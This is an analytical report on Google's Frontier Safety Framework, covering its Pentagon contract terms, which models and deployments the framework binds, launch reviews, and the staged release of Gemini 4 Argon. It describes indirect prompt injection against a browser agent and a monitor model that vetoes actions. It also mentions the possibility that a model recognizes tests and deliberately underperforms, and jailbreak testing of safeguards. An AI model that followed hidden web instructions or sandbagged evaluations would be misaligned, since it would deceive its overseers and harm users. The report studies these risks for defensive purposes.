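Google and the department agreed that the technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance of people in the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Legal experts told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan, for her article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the department. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract offered some guarantee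 against certain kinds of mass surveillance and Google's did not, though he cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. He also read Google's terms as obliging the company to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google therefore states much the same limits as OpenAI but has less power to insist on them.

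The War Department confirmed the arrangement on May 1 in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which covers Google and seven other companies. The department announced "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making", and mentioned no limits on weapons or surveillance. In a letter to the defense secretary that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress almost no details of the contracts. She requested the full wording and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms.

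### Employees' protests and management's answers

Google's managers had retreated over Project Maven, but this time they told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to, Beatrice Nolan reported. A Google DeepMind researcher told her that the company had never clearly informed employees about the deal, and that the protest letter had since reached about a thousand signatures. That is far fewer than the 4,000 who signed in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and Google's decision to close many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organize.

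Google also had more to lose than in 2018. Anthropic's experience showed what might happen to a company that refused, and Google could point to competitors that had signed similar terms. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a public statement in which Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security.

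Turner resigned. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director quit in June over the military contracts, accusing management of having lost its "moral compass". In August, Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind and Dean left Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) mentioned "a groundswell of pushback" from employees when reporting these changes, but that does not show that the Pentagon deal caused them. Dean said he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, and Turner acknowledges that no public information ties Dean's departure to the contract.

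Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter: "I no longer believe that our technology will have a net positive impact". Her reasoning was close to Google's own balancing test, but she reached the opposite conclusion.

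Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its acceptable use policies and the AI Principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's reporting. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had also resigned that month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to control or veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them. Both statements can be true, since Google may have reviewed the contract carefully but have no way to check what the Pentagon does under it.

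### Which rules govern a military use

Suppose an intelligence analyst uses Gemini on a classified network to rank buildings for an air strike, and an officer approves each target. The AI Principles applied when Google decided whether to sign the contract, but they give Google no say over this strike. The FSF may have required a risk assessment before Google released the model, but ranking targets for a lawful customer isn't one of the FSF's misuse scenarios. The contract's language on autonomous weapons also has little bearing, because a human approves the targets. The law of armed conflict and the department's own policies govern the strike.

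If the department removed the officer, the contract would at least express disapproval, but Google could not enforce it. Warren notes that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main safeguard is a department directive requiring that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is vague, and the department interprets the phrase itself. Warren asked whether it planned to change the directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Axios cites, wants Congress to guarantee human operators at least five seconds to decide, because with less time they may approve whatever the system proposes.

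The 2018 prohibition would have made the clearest difference on surveillance. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data from brokers and have AI assemble them into profiles of individual Americans. Terms allowing "any lawful government purpose" would permit this. The 2018 principles prohibited surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, which can be stricter than US law. Google might still have argued that it was only supplying a general tool, but it would have had to make that argument before agreeing to give up its veto.

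The contract could also interfere with the FSF. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google may depend on filters and monitoring to keep the risk acceptable, yet it has agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. In its risk assessment, Google could reasonably treat vetted military staff as less likely than the general public to misuse a model. Still, the FSF has no stated rule for a customer who can ask Google to loosen its safeguards after release.

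Google's ethics review seems to work best when the company knows in advance what it is being asked to build. Google could judge the drone-swarm contest it left in February because the purpose was clear from the name. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner asks how Google can weigh the benefits and harms of lawful purposes that it will never learn about. A review of the contract can weigh those benefits and harms only once and in general terms, before anyone has used the model.

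## Which Google organizations, products and models the framework binds

Whether the FSF applied when Google supplied Gemini to the Pentagon depends on which organization the framework binds, which models count as frontier models, and which uses count as external. The first and third are easy to settle here, because Google made Gemini and the Pentagon is outside Google. Many of Google's other models and customers are harder to classify.

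### From Google DeepMind to Google

Google DeepMind wrote the FSF, and under version 2.0 its AGI Safety Council was to oversee the framework's use. Version 3.1 refers only to Google.

Google extended the FSF from Google DeepMind to the whole company gradually, rather than all at once in April 2026. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind already presented the FSF as a complement to Google's safety practices and relied on tests of Google's security infrastructure. That version described the FSF as enabling "AI innovation and deployment", which became "Google’s AI innovation and deployment" in version 3.1. The more useful addition in 3.1 is a glossary that treats use within Google as internal and use outside Google as external. Use by an engineer in Google Cloud is therefore internal, just like use by a researcher at Google DeepMind.

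The FSF has little practical effect on Google Cloud, Search and Android, because its duties apply to models and not to the products that contain them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for a fast, inexpensive Gemini model, lists the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, several developer tools and Google Cloud's agent platform as distribution channels. One frontier assessment of the model covers all of these channels. An Android feature that runs on an assessed Gemini model would presumably rely on that model's assessment too, so none of the three divisions has to carry out its own.

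The company-wide wording matters more in two other situations. If a team in Android or Cloud trained a frontier model without Google DeepMind's involvement, version 3.1 would still cover it. And if Cloud engineers used Gemini to build Google's internal security systems, that would be a high-risk internal use. Both could have gone unreviewed under a policy that covered only Google DeepMind. But version 3.1 doesn't name anyone in Cloud, Search or Android who has to notice such a case and report it.

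### What counts as a frontier model

Under the glossary's definition, a frontier model must come close to or exceed other Google models in reasoning and acting as an agent. It must also be trained on a large data set, show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have "high-impact capabilities".

The generality requirement excludes narrow tools, such as a model that only forecasts the weather. "High-impact" adds little, because Google doesn't define it. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so under that law a developer has to compare its model with those of other companies.

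In the comparison with its own models, Google presumably means its best current ones. Read literally, the comparison would include almost any new general model, since almost all of them exceed some older Google model, and that is too broad for a frontier category. Google doesn't specify how close to its best models a model must come.

Its best models also change quickly. In late October 2026, the Google executive Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced that model as Google's strongest. Three weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier class within a year or two without becoming any less capable. The CCLs don't shift with the frontier. Unless defenses improve, a level of hacking skill that is dangerous in Google's best model of 2026 will still be dangerous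 in a cheap model of 2028, which may be well behind the frontier by then.

Google "may also apply" its lighter check for gains in capability to models that are not on the frontier, to find out whether they need a full assessment. The check draws on a model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its benchmark scores. Google decides whether to run it, and no score or other trigger in the FSF makes it compulsory.

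Google has applied the FSF even to its Flash models, which are built for speed and low cost. The definition doesn't exclude cheap models. In December 2025, the frontier section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* referred to tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. By August 2026, a Flash model had its own full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a result for every CCL and TCL, and the model reached none of them.

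It did reach the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber risk. In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate and usable information from the model for every stage of two attack scenarios. Google still placed it below the CCL, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. Google sells this model for less than half the price of comparable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet it came close enough to a severe-risk threshold to trigger an alert. That is a good reason for Google not to choose which models to test by price or size.

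It is less clear whether the framework covers Gemma, Google's family of small models that anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights is certainly an external release, but Google calls the Gemma models "lightweight", which suggests that they fall short of the frontier. This is an inference and could change. If a Gemma model did reach a CCL, the FSF would not automatically forbid its release. Google could waive the usual security level for the weights if it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It would still have to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level, which is difficult when users can remove the model's safeguards.

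### New versions of an assessed model

Google counts two releases as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run", the long first stage of training. Their version numbers and product names don't affect whether they count as the same model.

Under version 3.0 of the FSF, Google had to reassess a model after any material gain in capability, until it retired the model or released a more capable one. Google removed that end point in version 3.1, but it now has to reassess a model only if it believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Older models therefore stay under the rule for longer, while fewer updates will need a full assessment.

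Google relied on the rule for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It found no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the FSF's domains compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and concluded from the older model's results that the new one was "unlikely to reach any" TCL or CCL. In the same card, Google DeepMind advertises better performance in software engineering and in office work done by agents. Both statements can be true, but software engineering skill is useful for hacking and AI research. Gemini 3.7 Flash had also already reached the cyber alert threshold, so there was little room for error. The frontier section gives no scores for checking the comparison.

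Google has also done a new review for a model from a family it had already tested. It released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, gave it a comprehensive FSF review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models.

Specialized versions of a model are a harder case. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned to publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert worried that Google would then stop publishing separate results for versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they come from. Another specialized version, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, operates software on a user's behalf. Its entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted database, refers to the Gemini 2.5 Pro results for CBRN and cyber testing.

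A newer example is Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google supplies to selected security teams. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to November 5, 2026, has no separate card for it. If the model shares a foundational training run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, as its name suggests, Google had to determine whether the changes made it materially more capable. Google may have done so, but outsiders have no published result for cybersecurity, the domain where the answer matters most.

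### What each kind of deployment requires

Google distinguishes releases by who receives the model and, for releases inside the company, also by what the recipients use it for. The table lists version 3.1's requirements for a frontier model.

| Deployment | Who uses the model | Full capability assessment | Misuse safeguards at a TCL or CCL | ML R&D and misalignment safeguards at a TCL or CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
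| External | Anyone outside Google, up to the general public | Required before the first release | Required, with approval before release | Required, with approval before release |
| Low-risk external | A small, private group outside Google, such as trusted testers | Google may skip it if the risk would be acceptable even for a model at a TCL or CCL | Required, but the small scale counts in favor of approval | Required, but the small scale counts in favor of approval |
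| Internal | Google employees, for ordinary work | No fixed deadline | Not required | Not required |
| High-risk internal | Google employees, for work that could enable severe harm | No fixed deadline | Not required | Required, with approval before use |

Once a model has reached a threshold, Google must judge the security of the model's weights to be adequate, even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

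Google requires misuse safeguards only for external use because it considers its ordinary controls on employees, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to prevent misuse by insiders. That is plausible for a company that knows who its staff are and can see what they do, but the controls are less reassuring against an employee who passes every check and later misuses a model, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

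For ML R&D, version 3.0 required safeguards for "large scale" internal deployment, while version 3.1 requires them for "high-risk" internal deployment. The new wording targets risk better, since ten engineers who let a model run AI experiments on its own could do more damage than ten thousand employees who use it to summarize meetings. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to recognize that a use is high-risk rather than just count users.

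The timing is less satisfactory, because Google's only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the first external release. Suppose Google kept a new model in-house for six months and used it to automate AI research. It would have to apply safeguards if the model had reached a threshold, but it would have no deadline for finding out. Google says that it runs its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, and the pace of its research would give it some evidence. For a model at the stealth and situational awareness TCL, it also promises periodic reviews that take high-risk internal uses into account. None of this requires Google to test a model before its researchers start relying on it.

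The exemption for low-risk external releases depends on whether a release is "small scale and private". Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported a staged release of this sort. Google gives security organizations special access to its models through the Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* restricts use of the models to internal security teams and requires their employers to track that use. The program is clearly private, but 650 organizations, some of them operating hospitals, power networks or banks, are hard to call small scale. Google did assess Gemini 4 Argon under the FSF, but it sets no maximum number of users for the exemption, so it is unclear how large a release could be exempt.

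### Video, music and robotics models

Veo 3 generates video with sound from a written description or an image. It does not plan or carry out tasks as an agent, so it probably falls outside the definition of a frontier model, and Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) does not mention the FSF. Google still looked for some of the dangers the FSF covers. It found little evidence of risk from self-replication, tool use or cyberattacks, and limited capability in CBRN and explosives. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) refers to the Veo 3 card for the evaluation approach and reports no decline in safety.

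The more obvious danger from a video model is deception. Google found that Veo 3 could make deepfakes, though worse ones than dedicated tools produce. Even if Veo were a frontier model, deepfakes would fit the FSF badly, because its harmful manipulation CCL concerns changes in people's beliefs and behavior "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording describes a persuasive chatbot, and a voter who sees a fake speech on social media is not interacting with Veo. Mass deception by video is therefore left mainly to Google's other rules.

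Lyria 3 turns text into songs. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026) covers filtering, adversarial testing and ethics reviews, but not frontier risks. Testing a songwriting system for bioweapons risks would probably reveal little.

But Google is starting to merge its media models with Gemini, which makes the product categories less useful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that "combines Gemini’s intelligence with our generative media models", beginning with video. The definition of a frontier model has no exception for models that produce video, so Omni Flash is one if it can reason and act about as well as Google's best models.

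Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers a model that helps robots understand their surroundings and plan what to do. Google built it by training Gemini 3.5 Flash on extra data, so under the glossary it is probably a version of that model and needs at least a check for new capabilities. The card has no frontier safety section, though it refers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card on several other subjects and reports that the two models comply with Google's content rules about equally well. Google may have made the check without reporting it, or may have skipped it, assuming that training a model to understand rooms and objects would not make it better at building weapons.

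That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves out people's main fear about robots, which is that they will hurt someone. None of the FSF's four domains covers a robot that drops a heavy object on a worker. Google handles that danger through separate safety tests and through terms of use that bar customers from using the model where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure people. A related model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, runs on the robot itself, outputs only movements, and is available to trusted testers. It is probably not a frontier model because its output is so narrow, and if it were, Google could argue that its release was low-risk.

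### Gemini in other companies' products

Suppose a chemical company uses Google Cloud to fine-tune Gemini, training it further on a smaller set of examples from the company's own research. The FSF applied to the original release because Gemini was released outside Google. The FSF doesn't settle whether the tuned model is a new version that Google must check. Its base capabilities still come from Google's training run, which suggests that it is the same model. Google also wrote the rule on new versions around its own training, and repeating even a light assessment for every customer would be impractical.

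The more natural reading is that Google should allow for fine-tuning in advance. Google says it will try to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, not just the model itself. When it estimates the remaining risk, it may also consider later gains in capability and the chance that someone will disable the safeguards. An assessment that ignored what a chemical company's data could add to a model would be poor, but the FSF does not explicitly mention fine-tuning by customers.

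If a phone maker pays Google to use a Gemini model in its own assistant, that is also an external release, even if the assistant carries another brand and its users never learn that it runs on Gemini. The low-risk exemption would not apply, because millions of people would use the model. A customized version would fall under the rule on new versions if Google did the customizing.

Several of Google's safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and account suspensions, work best when Google can see who is using a model and what they are asking it. A partner that did not share its users' identities and conversations with Google would weaken these safeguards, and a partner that ran the model on its own servers would also need to protect the weights. The FSF has no separate rule for such partners, so Google would have to address these problems in the contract and count any that remained against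 the release when it judged the risk.

Google Cloud also offers other developers' models, which the FSF almost certainly does not cover. Google compares a frontier model with "other Google models", which implies that the model is itself Google's, and elsewhere it mentions "non-Google" models only for comparison. In its security guidance, Google Cloud also separates "external or partner models" from the rest and tells customers how to block them. Any frontier policy for such a model would have to come from its developer.

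The FSF does not prevent Google Cloud from selling a rival's model that is as capable as Gemini but has weaker safeguards. Google could then profit from that model and also cite it as a reason to accept more misuse risk from Gemini, as the FSF allows.

### Biology models

Google DeepMind's best-known scientific models are in biology. Its biology models include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, which predict the effects of genetic changes, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins. Each does one kind of task extremely well but lacks the generality that the definition requires, so they are very probably not frontier models. Google's index of model cards has sections for Gemini, media generation, robotics and Gemma, but none for biology.

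A protein-design tool could still help someone make a toxin. The FSF's CBRN thresholds don't fit this case well, because they are based on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources, who may not know what to do with a designed protein. An expert would know, but Google didn't set the levels with well-funded experts in mind. The optional check for models below the frontier could cover a biology model, though Google designed it to detect gains in capability, not to assess a specialist tool from scratch.

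The FSF is more likely to apply to these models through Gemini, because Google tries to test a frontier model with the tools an attacker would have. A protein-design program is safer on its own because using it requires expertise. An agent that could run the program and explain the results to a beginner would remove that requirement. A good CBRN assessment of Gemini should therefore include publicly available tools of this kind.

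### Waymo and Isomorphic Labs

The FSF does not mention Alphabet, so the most natural reading is that it does not cover models that Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, which are also Alphabet companies, build for themselves. This makes little difference for Waymo's driving software, since a system that only drives would not be general enough to be covered anyway, and its main risk is a crash. The omission of Isomorphic Labs is more serious, because software that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules could also help someone search for them. That company's models fall outside the framework both because they are specialized and because Google doesn't own them.

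It is less clear which rules apply when Google lets one of these companies use Gemini. Google defines an external release as one to "entities outside of Google" and an internal one as "restricted to Google employees". On a literal reading, a release to Waymo's engineers is external because they work for Waymo. But people often use "Google" to mean the whole Alphabet group, and Google does not rule out that meaning. If a Gemini model had reached the CBRN threshold, it would need approved misuse safeguards before Isomorphic's chemists could use it if Google counted them as outsiders, but not if it counted them as its own employees.

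## How launch reviews and frontier evaluations fit together

After testing a frontier model, Google holds a launch review to decide whether to release it. The review also covers risks outside the FSF. The company has reviewed AI projects since 2018, six years before it wrote the FSF.

### The AI Principles reviews

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, and six months later it described a structure for reviewing projects against them. A council of senior executives at the top handled the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products or technologies. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet sat below the council and advised on the technology and its uses, according to the news site 9to5Google. The Responsible Innovation team reviewed individual projects.

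Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* lists the specialists the central team consulted, including experts in security, privacy, human rights, the social sciences and machine learning fairness. The team also consulted Google's employee resource groups, associations of staff with a shared background or interest, on cultural questions. All these people worked inside the company. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 but dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members.

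Google's summary of the process divided a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas. They chose the principles that applied to the project, estimated the scale of its possible benefits and harms, and consulted specialists. They then decided whether Google should go ahead, unless the project might affect several products, in which case the executive council decided.

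The reviewers treated past decisions as precedents. In 2018 Google decided not to offer developers a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The summary later cited the company's approach to facial recognition as an example of a precedent. A team proposing another product that matched faces would therefore have had to explain why its case was different.

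Most early reviews were easier to resolve. Google found that Cloud AutoML, a tool that helps customers train their own models, met the principles once it included guidelines on fairness. It also changed some research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading software), which could help deaf people follow a conversation but also help someone eavesdrop from a distance. Google let the work continue and had the researchers spell out its benefits for disabled people and the limits that made misuse harder.

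Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes a more formal version of the process. Reviewers rated each project's risk by how badly people and society could be affected if "solutions did not exist or were to fail". If "solutions" means safeguards, as seems most likely, the rating resembled the FSF's inherent risk assessment. Reviewers worked with the team to fix any medium or high risk they found. They could approve a project, approve it with conditions or recommendations, or refuse it.

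By then the top body was called the Advanced Technology Review Council. Its members were senior managers from Google's research, product and business sides, and they made the final decisions on new AI applications that might affect several product areas. The criterion for referral was how much of Google's business a decision affected, so a dangerous feature in a single product would not have met it, although the 2018 rule on complex and difficult cases would probably have covered it.

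Both accounts also describe review as something a team "can request", and neither includes a rule that a team must do so. Reviewers could find projects on their own, but a team with a tight deadline and a controversial product had an obvious reason not to request a review.

### How many reviews Google carried out

Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months. According to the news aggregator Best of AI, the Responsible Innovation team carried out over 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. In its update on responsible innovation, Google put the total since 2019 in the thousands.

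These figures show that reviews were routine at Google, but they are a poor guide to how strict the reviewers were. A team that refused one project in five could have reported the same total number of reviews as a team that refused one in five hundred. In 2018 Google said that most projects had aligned with the principles, and that it had modified some and held back a "small number", but it gave no figures for these categories.

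The team had about 30 people in 2023 and completed roughly ten reviews a week. That pace is manageable if most cases are simple and specialists elsewhere help, but it leaves less time for a product like Bard, which millions of people would use for purposes nobody could list in advance.

### How Google reorganized the reviewers

Google changed the arrangement several times. The *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reported that the company had revised its separate process for reviewing research, to make it more consistent and transparent, after "a prominent researcher" left. The description fits Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics specialist who left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google also moved dozens of research and technical teams working on responsible AI into one organization. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) announced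 a larger central operations team for applying the principles.

A bigger change came in January 2024, when the Responsible Innovation team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to a Wired passage carried by OODA Loop. The team had been part of the office of compliance and integrity, within the global affairs division. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* identified the leader as Jen Gennai, the team's founder, and reported that 90% of its members had moved to trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services.

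Some employees doubted that Google could still meet its promises on responsible AI. A team whose job is to question projects can lose influence when it joins a much larger group with other work to do, and this one lost its founder at the same time. Google's spokesperson said the change would strengthen the work and extend it across the company. That is plausible too, because trust and safety staff see how people misuse products after launch and can act on what they find. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the reviewers did not move into a division that builds products.

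Wired relied mainly on four people familiar with the changes. Their accounts are evidence of the reorganization and the worry it caused, but they don't establish whether later reviews were weaker. To judge that, an outsider would need to compare approvals and refusals before and after January 2024, which Google's published totals don't allow.

Trust and safety still has a leading role. Laurie Richardson, the vice president who runs it, signed the foreword to Google's February 2026 progress report, which describes the current system.

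### Approving a model and approving a product

Under that system, models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, while applications go through expert risk reviews and specialized forums. Google says in general terms that its AI launches undergo expert review, which is firmer than the old arrangement, where a team could request a review. Google does not list the Advanced Technology Review Council among the reviewing bodies.

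Google separates the two decisions because the same model can be safe enough in one product and not in another. For example, one version of the Chrome browser lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites for the user. In the model review, Google can test how well Gemini resists indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping an AI agent will follow them. But no model resists every attack, and an agent in a browser may have access to the user's email and bank account, so the product needs its own protections.

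For Chrome, Google added a second AI model that checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't match the user's intentions. Google also limited the agent to data connected with the task and required the user to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. None of these protections changes Gemini. A reviewer would have needed to know about both the browser and the model's test results to judge whether the protections were adequate and how often they would be needed.

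The main danger of Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, is a loss of privacy, which no FSF threshold measures. Google let users choose whether to connect each new source of data, and they could turn personalization off for a conversation. Google also applies stricter protections for users under 18, and releases products in stages in different countries so that it has time to consider other languages and local conditions.

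An approved model can therefore end up in a product that Google refuses to launch. But if Google had not accepted a model's severe risks, a product team could not fix that by adding a confirmation button, because the FSF's requirements would still apply to any release outside the company. Proposing a narrower product could help, since Google may consider the scale of a release when it judges the remaining risk.

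The AGI Futures Council only advises and is not part of the launch review or frontier evaluation process. Google lists four subjects for the council's discussions: spreading the benefits of AGI, priorities in technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and progress toward national and international standards.

The council might still influence a release indirectly. For example, if it recommended that Google spend more on safeguards against biological misuse, and management agreed, the Launch Review forum might later review a stronger safety case. The council also involves Alphabet's directors in discussing these risks. But a director who objected to a particular model would have to go to management or the full board, because Google has given the council no power to stop a launch.

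### Where the frontier assessment enters

The FSF adds a condition to the model route. For a new frontier model, the sequence runs as follows:

1. Google carries out the critical capability assessment. If the model has reached no TCL or CCL, the launch review continues with the other risks alone.
2. If the model has reached a threshold, Google assesses the remaining risk and, for a CCL, writes a safety case.
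3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the FSF, no external release of the model may happen before this decision.
4. The Launch Review forum approves the release of the model, and the application reviews deal with the products that use it.
5. After release, Google may revise the safety case as it learns from incidents and monitoring. Any material revision goes back to the governance function.

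The order of the third and fourth steps is an inference, since Google described the two processes in separate documents. The step of reviewing safety cases before external launches predates version 3.1 of the FSF, as Google DeepMind (2025) described it when introducing version 3.0.

The governance function in the third step may be the Launch Review forum. That would make sense, because the forum already approves models and a safety case is evidence about a model. In version 2.0, Google named separate councils that might do similar work. If one forum makes both decisions, the same people consider the commercial case for a launch and the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps in the same meeting, whereas with two bodies, either could stop the release.

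A safety case also has to match the release it supports. Google DeepMind requires the governance function to judge how much "the proposed external deployment" would increase the likelihood of harm. A safety case for releasing a model to a few hundred vetted companies may rely on Google knowing who they are. The same argument would fail for a free app, because an attacker could open a new account whenever Google closed the old one.

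A product launch can therefore sometimes give Google reason to re-examine a model it has already approved. Suppose Google approved a model at the cyber CCL for business customers whose identities it had checked, and a year later wanted to put the same model in a consumer app. A new capability assessment might be unnecessary, but many more people might misuse the model, and the original safety case might not cover them. In practice, Google's model cards cover many products with one assessment, which suggests that it tries to anticipate the widest planned release from the start.

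### Gemini 4 Argon before its release

Gemini 4 Argon was a test of most of this procedure in the autumn of 2026. It was a new frontier model by any reading of the FSF, so it needed a full critical capability assessment before general release. When Google announced it, Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in the company's charts, according to a VentureBeat count that Riley cited.

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for cyber risk and biological risk (the latter is part of the FSF's CBRN level), and it wrote safety cases for both. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than finding that the model had reached the levels. A model may answer exam questions about viruses as well as an expert, yet be little help to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying. Testers cannot settle the matter by letting someone attempt an attack. When the evidence leaves real doubt,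 the cautious course is to treat the model as if it had reached the level and ask whether the safeguards are good enough.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows that logic. For each kind of misuse, Google described the threats it considered, tested the model against the CCL and brought in independent testers. In the CBRN assessment, it also considered whether Argon might recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. Google then tested the safeguards in cyber and CBRN, the two domains where it had doubts, to see how much of the dangerous material they covered and how well they withstood jailbreaks.

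The report includes capability tests, which bear on whether Argon could help an attacker who faced no safeguards, and safeguard tests, which bear on whether an actual user could get that help. A safety case most needs evidence from the safeguard tests, because it starts from the assumption that Argon may be able to help an attacker.

Google's staff had Argon before outsiders did. Riley reported on September 30 that thousands of employees were already using it, and that its agents were converting old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. One project was Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, with more than 800,000 lines of code. The FSF did not require approved misuse safeguards for this use because the users were employees.

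The Zircon work might also have required approval as a high-risk internal use, because the core of an operating system controls everything that runs on it and a hidden flaw there could be serious. If Google classed the work that way, and if Argon had reached the threshold for stealth and situational awareness or one of those for AI research, the governance function would have had to accept the risk first. Google decides what counts as high-risk, and a careful review by human programmers might have been enough to keep this project out of the category.

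### The release in two stages

Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, announced the model on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Outside Google, it went first to members of the Fairwind Program for vetted cybersecurity defenders, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. He wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google said it was still strengthening safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development, and would gather feedback from testers before a wider release.

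Giving defenders a head start makes good sense for cyber risk, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the side that gets it first has an advantage. If a hospital's software supplier uses Argon to find and repair a flaw in early October, an attacker who finds the same flaw in November can't exploit it. The benefit depends on how fast defenders can repair what they find, and a two-week head start leaves little time to fix and distribute software.

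The delay did much less to reduce biological risk. Defenders cannot fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they patch software, and preparing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes far longer than two weeks. For the biological CCL, the delay helped mainly by giving Google time to improve Argon's refusals and other safeguards. The two safety cases therefore had to rest on somewhat different arguments, even though they covered the same model and release schedule.

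According to Riley, Fairwind members received a version of the model without the usual cyber safeguards because defenders need to study attacks. A cyber safety case for those users therefore had to rely on Google's choice of members and the controls inside their organizations, rather than on the model's refusals.

If Google followed the FSF, someone had accepted a safety case for the limited release by September 30. If Google had finished the capability assessment by that date, its doubts about the two CCLs meant that it needed safety cases before Fairwind members could use the model. If it had not finished, it could have used the low-risk exemption, but the governance function may grant that exemption only if the risk would be acceptable even for a model at a CCL, and that judgment also requires a safety case. The published safety report is dated October.

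### The US government's part

Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access to Argon, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. In June, Washington had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, which were already public. The government then set up a voluntary process for examining the most powerful models before release. The day before Google announced Argon, Pichai and other technology executives signed an accord at the White House promising to police the risks of their own systems.

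The process is voluntary, so Google did not need the government's permission to release the model. The government could still influence a launch, because the episode with Anthropic gave Google a strong reason to cooperate. A company that surprises officials with a dangerous model may have to withdraw it after customers have started to depend on it.

Outsiders can do little to judge how much influence it had. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the process were still confidential. The public would see only a release, whether the examination was careful and found nothing wrong or was brief and superficial.

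Under a separate and narrower provision of the FSF, Google aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The early access to Argon went further, because officials could try the model themselves and Google let them do so without first concluding that the public was in danger. That access also depended on a US government policy that could change, whereas the FSF provision is in Google's own rules.

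### Who decided what

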